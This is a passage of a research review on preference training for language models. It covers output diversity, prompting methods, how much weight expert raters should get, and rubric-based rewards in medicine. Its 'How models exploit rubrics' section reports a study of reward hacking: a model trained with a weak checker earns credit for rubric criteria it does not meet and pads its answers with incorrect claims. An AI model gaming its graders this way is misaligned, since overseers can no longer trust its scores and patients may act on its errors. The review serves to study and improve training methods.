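Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a base model's variety prompting could recover, using poems from Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The base model's poems scored 45.4 for variety. After DPO, poems from ordinary requests scored 10.8 (24% of the base model's score), and those from Verbalized Sampling scored about 30 (67%). The missing third is hard to interpret because some of the base model's variety may have come from bad poems.

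A prompt that draws out unusual answers might also draw out false or dangerous ones. On 300 factual questions, the answer the models assigned the highest probability was correct 32.9% of the time with this prompt, compared with 31.0% for ordinary requests. On 353 harmful requests, six models refused 97.5% of the time with the prompt and 98.2% without it. These checks show no sign of serious harm, though in practice people making harmful requests may combine this prompt with other tricks.

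In one experiment, the extra variety was useful for generating training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems each and fine-tuned small models on them. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on problems written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with problems from plain lists and 36.1% with problems from Verbalized Sampling.

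### Do the probabilities matter?

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with asking the model for every answer it could think of. Its measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the quality scores of all the different answers, divided by the highest possible total. The table shows results for 50 answers to each of 92 open-ended questions. The tagged format, in which the model puts each answer between markers, comes from the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

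| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| List all answers with probabilities | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Tagged list | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| Tagged list with probabilities | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The plain list did best with both models. In the tagged format, adding probabilities made almost no difference. However, Liu and colleagues asked for every possible answer, while Zhang and colleagues asked for five, and a model may handle probabilities better in a short list. The comparison also covers only two models, neither recent. Together, the two papers suggest that most of the benefit comes from letting the model see its earlier answers as it writes new ones, and that adding probabilities helps in some settings at most.

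Asking for a list can increase variety but lower the quality of individual answers, which the overall scores don't show. With a model chosen at random for each question, Liu and colleagues found 14 different answers among 50 when they requested one at a time, and 28 when they requested all 50 as a list. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and later answers in a list tended to be worse than earlier ones. On another set of questions, listed answers were about a third as long. Lists are therefore more useful for short answers, such as titles for a memoir, than for long ones, such as a finished chapter.

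The paper's main proposal is to choose the best model for each question. The best of 18 open models reached 23.8% coverage on its own, and picking the best model for every question in hindsight would have reached 33.0%. A program that predicted the best model in advance reached 26.3%. No model was always best, even among recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Among single models, an OLMo model with only 1 billion parameters had the highest coverage score. It gave 43 different answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24 different answers with an average quality of 5.0 and received a lower score. Coverage adds up quality across answers, so it can rank many mediocre answers above fewer good ones, even though many users would prefer the 24 better answers.

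### Is the lost variety still in the model?

Researchers disagree about whether users can recover variety after training has removed it. Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their Olmo 3 experiments that the narrowing is in the model's weights, so changes made when the model is in use can't undo it. In Zhang and colleagues' test on poems, a prompt raised variety to two-thirds of the base model's level, recovering a little over half of what training had removed. Rewording the request also increased variety in Schaeffer and colleagues' test, though it did not clearly add new ideas.

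These studies measured different kinds of variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied a model's answers are by default. They drew 16 separate answers to an unchanged prompt, and the change they tested was making the model skip its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues measured how many different answers a model can give when it can use its earlier answers to avoid repetition. They changed the prompt and had the model write lists, with the earlier answers in each list available as it generated the next.

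A model asked for a coffee joke could give the mugging joke 99 times out of 100 and still be able to produce 200 others. Its default would be extremely narrow, but asking for a list of jokes would bring out many of the others. The weights determine how the model responds to both prompts, so showing that a habit is in the weights doesn't rule out avoiding it with a different prompt.

If a million people each ask for one joke, most will hear the same one, however many jokes the model could list. A service could avoid this by requesting a list and showing each user one item from it. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they used a model to simulate people being asked to donate to charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies, and the program picked one at random. The largest gap between simulated and real donations, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.39 with ordinary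 requests to 0.29 with plain lists and 0.20 with Verbalized Sampling.

Another comparison suggests that prompts recover only part of the variety that training removed. Springer and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions at sizes up to 72 billion parameters. Asking for ideas first and asking for several stories at once both helped, but the tuned models' stories remained clearly less varied than the base models'. Variety increased with size in the base models but mostly decreased in the tuned ones.

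Training can also damage the range of answers a model is able to give. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, one-sided training left models unable to identify which answer the other side would give. Asking for a list of answers cannot recover one that the model can no longer identify.

None of these studies checked whether the answers that return are the ones that disappeared. A prompt might bring out new but ordinary stories while the base model's few brilliant ones stay lost, and average quality scores can't show whether this happened. A better test would ask Olmo 3 checkpoints from every stage of training for lists of stories. Expert readers would pick the best story from each batch without knowing which stage it came from, and the researchers would check whether the base model's rare but good ideas reappear in the later lists.

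### The methods compared

The last column of the table shows whether researchers have tested each method on models much larger than about 8 billion parameters.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence | Larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Which pairs DPO learns from | Many scored answers per prompt | Much more varied names and word lists, modest gain in stories | No |
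| DARLING | Reward | A classifier that training may exploit | Better quality and novelty than training on quality alone | Yes |
| MARA | Reward | Ignores quality differences above a threshold | Clear gain on a simple task, mixed on creative questions | No |
| Separate entropy weight | Penalty | A second weight to tune, risk of nonsense | More varied text and viewpoints | No |
| Annotation-anchored training | What the model writes before its answer | New pretraining | Closed about 85% of the gap in stories, tested only with SFT | No |
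| Higher temperature | Sampling of each token | More errors, especially in long texts | Small gains before quality falls | Yes |
| Verbalized Sampling | Prompt | Longer outputs, slightly lower quality | 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in creative writing | Yes |
| Listing all answers | Prompt | Shorter answers that get worse down the list | Matched or beat Verbalized Sampling in most of one comparison | Yes |

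## Would giving experts more say help?

Methods that restore variety leave open who decides which answers are good. If most raters can't tell a better answer from a more familiar one, developers could give more weight to the raters who can.

Suppose nine raters in ten are laypeople, who pick a typical answer over a better one 60% of the time, and one in ten is an expert, who picks the better answer 95% of the time. If every vote counts equally, the typical answer gets 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5% of the votes. If experts instead hold a share w of the total weight, the typical answer gets 60% − 55% × w, which falls below half once w passes about 18%. For the better answer to win, each expert's vote would have to count more than twice as much as a layperson's.

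The table shows the best possible distribution at β = 0.1 if the two answers start out equally likely.

| Votes per expert | Experts' share of the weight | Weighted vote for the better answer | Better answer's share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45.5% | 14% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 54% | 82% |
| 5 | 36% | 60% | 98% |
| 9 | 50% | 68% | 99.9% |

Giving experts more weight changes which answer wins, but only one answer still wins. Outputs vary most when the two groups' preferences cancel out exactly. Giving experts even more weight narrows the outputs again, because the experts in this example agree with one another more than laypeople do. This narrowing is welcome if the typical answer is wrong, but if both answers are good, users lose one. A developer who wants to keep both still needs a method for preserving variety.

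The weight experts need also depends on the starting model. If the typical answer starts out ten times as common as the one experts prefer, experts need about 29% of the weight just to make the two equally likely.

### How differently do experts choose?

In medicine, the gap between experts and laypeople seems smaller than in this example. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions from public preference datasets, whose labels mostly reflect ordinary users' judgements. Three physicians judged each pair again and matched the original labels 60–64% of the time. All three agreed on 55% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Physicians therefore disagreed with the labels only somewhat more often than with one another.

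In fiction, expert and general readers differ enough that giving experts more weight could reverse the overall preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 28 readers with creative writing training and 516 college-educated general readers compare passages by skilled writers with passages by prompted AI models. Their odds ratios imply that the trained readers preferred the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The trained readers would need about 24% of the weight to shift the pooled preference from the AI passages to the human ones. They also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, both groups preferred the AI passages.

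*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with a similar split. AI writing did well with average readers and badly with literary experts, though the human writers also differed from study to study. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated several medical chatbots about equally well, while five physicians saw clear differences. Both groups were tiny, but if laypeople can't distinguish the chatbots at all, hiring more of them won't help.

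Experts also respond to presentation. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected clinicians' votes on pairs of AI answers to clinical questions. In the about 5,200 comparisons where the clinician also rated both answers, the preferred answer was no more accurate than the other 39% of the time and no safer 46% of the time. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and safety did. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety.

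Their figures for individual votes support a milder conclusion. Most of those cases were ties. Clinicians chose an answer they had rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and one they had rated less safe 4.0% of the time. Choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is not a mistake, and completeness is part of the substance of medical advice. But these figures don't capture dangers that a clinician missed in both the vote and the rating. *MedArena* (2026) found that clinicians favoured answers with bold text, but adjusting for style changed its ranking of models only slightly.

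### Finding the reliable raters

The simplest way to add expertise is to hire specialists. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid its experts $250 an hour. Lyu and colleagues paid their physicians $24 an hour, and 632 hours of work cost about $15,200. At $250 an hour, the same work would have cost $158,000. Those 632 hours averaged little more than five minutes per question, which is not long for judging a difficult case.

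Expert raters may still be worth the expense. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human judgements can improve them further.

A cheaper approach is to work out from the votes who is reliable. This requires a record of who cast each vote. According to *REALM* (2026), most developers discard that record when they take a majority vote on the examples for SFT. *REALM* keeps it and estimates each person's expertise during training.

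The classic method comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. It begins by treating the majority's choice on each question as correct and estimates how often each rater is right by that standard. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with better records, and repeats both steps until the results settle. With two options and a rater who is right with probability a, the appropriate weight is

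log(a / (1 − a))

which is 2.94 for someone who is right 95% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time. The better rater's vote counts about seven times as much.

The method fails when the majority shares an error. Suppose laypeople favour the typical answer on every question, as in the opening example. Judged by the majority's answers, laypeople are right 60% of the time and experts only 5%. An expert's weight becomes log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, so an expert's vote for the better answer counts as strong evidence against it. More votes of the same kind don't help, because they are equally consistent with the experts being nearly always right and nearly always wrong.

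Adding easy questions helps less than one might expect. Suppose laypeople are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and make their shared mistake on the rest, while experts are right 95% of the time on everything. If the majority is right on all the easy questions and wrong on all the hard ones, experts agree with it 77% of the time and laypeople 76%, so the method gives both groups nearly the same weight. Test questions with known answers would correct this only if they included some that laypeople usually get wrong.

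*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each rater is and uses those estimates in preference training. On MultiPref, a public dataset with judgements from 227 people, it estimated that most raters were highly reliable and reduced the influence of a sizeable minority. The resulting models did better than ordinary DPO models in tests with AI judges. But that minority could include careless raters, knowledgeable raters who disagree with the rest, or both.

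Developers can also check whether raters are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But a consistent rater isn't necessarily an expert, since someone could be perfectly consistent by always picking the longer answer.

Expertise is also specific to a subject, so a panel of specialists helps only if each question reaches the right one. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of experts from 20 fields, and they judge like laypeople outside their own. Only one in 20 then knows the subject of a given question, and the typical answer wins 57 to 43, a wider margin than in the original panel. Sorting the questions by subject first avoids this. Lyu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to find their 7,034 medical questions among more than 100,000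 on all subjects. Questions that cross fields, such as whether an employer may ask about a diagnosis, would need more than one specialist.

### Does training on expert judgements work better?

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with experts' votes and the other with laypeople's. MultiPref would allow this, since each pair has four votes from people with different levels of expertise. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead used agreement among the four raters as a sign of how strong a preference was, and matched ordinary training on one test with about 30% fewer pairs. That supports keeping the individual votes, but it doesn't show whether the experts' votes were better.

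In other studies, professionals contribute their expertise by writing rubrics. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria from clinicians for 5,000 health conversations, and PRBench applies the same approach to law and finance. Both began as tests, but developers can also use such criteria to reward models during training.

Lyu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B with different rubrics for their medical questions. GPT-5.1 drafted the first set, and physicians corrected the drafts to make the second. The researchers and physicians condensed the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles, such as how to advise someone when an emergency can't be ruled out, and GPT-5.1 used those principles to write a third set.

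| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Separate safety and ethics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 85.3% |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 81.7% |
| Rubrics from the principles | 24.4% | 51.1% | 80.7% |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 87.2% |

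GPT-5.1's drafts account for 90% of the gain from the physicians' rubrics on the hard questions and 61% on the full set. Physicians' corrections improved both HealthBench scores but not the safety and ethics score. However, GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' preferred answer when it wrote the drafts, so the drafts also contain expert judgement. No version was trained on users' votes, so the study can't show how much better the physicians' votes were than users'.

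*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) separates the expert's knowledge from the work of writing the rubric. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with clinicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote from a reference answer, and 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote without one. Training it to imitate expert answers gave a score of only 20.4%. The clinicians' rubrics did not produce the highest score, even though the test used criteria of the same kind. It seems to matter that expert knowledge gets into the rubric, and a reference answer can supply that knowledge as well as a human author can.

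Without that knowledge, a rubric can be worse than none. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models writing rubrics from scratch missed the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu et al., 2026) found that a small model's accuracy at picking the better answer fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it first wrote a rubric for each question. Its rubrics often missed criteria, partly because it wrote them before reading the answers. A larger model's accuracy hardly changed.

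Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that good machine-written rubrics raised a judge's accuracy from 61% to 75%, while poor ones lowered it to 49%. Part of that difference comes from how the rubrics were sorted, because GPT-5 had classed them as good or poor partly by whether they distinguished the preferred answer from the other.

Experts' time may be better spent on general guidance than on a separate rubric for every question. Yue and colleagues replaced the rubrics with one set of instructions per subject area, and the small model's accuracy rose to 70.5%. A model wrote the instructions after studying 100 solved cases. The 119 medical principles worked in a similar way. An expert could check a few pages of such guidance far more easily than thousands of rubrics.

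### How models exploit rubrics

Models can over-optimize a rubric just as they can a reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with machine-written rubrics. One model checked answers against the criteria during training, and three leading models rechecked them afterwards.

With a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, the model increasingly got credit for criteria its answers didn't meet. Among medical criteria that the checker newly marked as met, the share that all three leading models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the answer satisfied only some parts of a criterion, but the checker marked the whole criterion as met. With a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

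But accurate checking could not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the three leading models used the rubric, they preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger checker on 86% of prompts, but when they didn't, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

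About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning to see a doctor, and less than 9% depended on avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the weighted share of "include this" items that the model satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share for "avoid this" items fell from 52% to 50%. Answers nearly tripled in length, and the number of incorrect claims grew.

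Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false statement. A short, correct answer with five of the facts scores 6. A long answer with eight of the facts and a dangerous error scores 8. The short answer scores higher only if making no false statement is worth more than three points.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether a different balance would solve the problem, and their evidence for this explanation is correlational. Answers that satisfied more "include this" items contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect did not rise. Much of the increase may therefore come from length alone, though the extra errors could still harm a patient who acts on them.

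Physicians' rubrics are better balanced than machine-written ones but have the same weakness. On HealthBench, 76% of the rubric weight rewards including something. The three leading models compared the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers in 68% of clear verdicts with the physicians' rubric and 43% without it. That gap is much smaller than with the machine-written rubrics, but the model had not trained on HealthBench, and doing so might have widened the gap.

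Experts may be most useful for writing the rubric items that list mistakes to avoid, because they know how answers in their field tend to go wrong. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the machine-written versions of these items left the score unchanged at 37.2%, perhaps because they were too generic to catch real mistakes. Refining a rubric by comparing pairs of great answers can also add missing criteria.

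Better scoring can help a model meet the criteria already in a rubric, but it can't supply missing ones, so errors the rubric doesn't mention still go unpenalized. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones. The model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained with fixed points for each criterion.

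### When experts disagree or don't exist

Experts often disagree for good reasons, and training can hide their disagreement. Lyu and colleagues used the majority view of their three physicians, which overruled one of them on 45% of the pairs. If two-thirds of specialists prefer one treatment and the rest prefer another, a model that initially recommended both equally often would, after training at β = 0.1, recommend the second only about once in 1,000 answers.

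Agreement among experts can also reflect shared taste. The trained readers in the fiction study came from leading American writing programmes, where they may have learned similar tastes as well as better judgement. Saakyan and colleagues found that automated scores for whether expressions fit their context predicted ordinary readers' preferences but not experts'. Laypeople who prefer a plainer story are not mistaken in the way that the rater who chooses a faulty program is. If the story is for them, giving experts more weight could make it worse.

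Giving experts more say may not help on questions beyond present knowledge, because experts may make the same mistake as other raters. In the early 1980s, most gastroenterologists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. As raters, they would probably have marked down an answer that blamed bacteria, which turned out to cause most ulcers. The untestable questions in alignment research raise the same problem, because nobody has a track record on them to show whose judgement deserves more weight.

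People disagree about who counts as an expert on questions of value. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for consulting raters: they may extend the developer's own judgement to more cases, provide evidence about the right answer, or have the authority to decide. It places early work at Anthropic in the evidence group, because the company chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Expertise is a good reason to give raters more weight as sources of evidence, but a much weaker one if they have a say because they represent the people the system affects.

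Many questions combine facts and values. An oncologist knows how likely a treatment is to extend a patient's life and what side effects to expect, but has no special authority on whether three more months are worth the pain. A rubric can have doctors check the facts and require the answer to leave the choice to the patient. But a single vote for the better answer combines both judgements, so giving doctors' votes more weight also gives more weight to their values.
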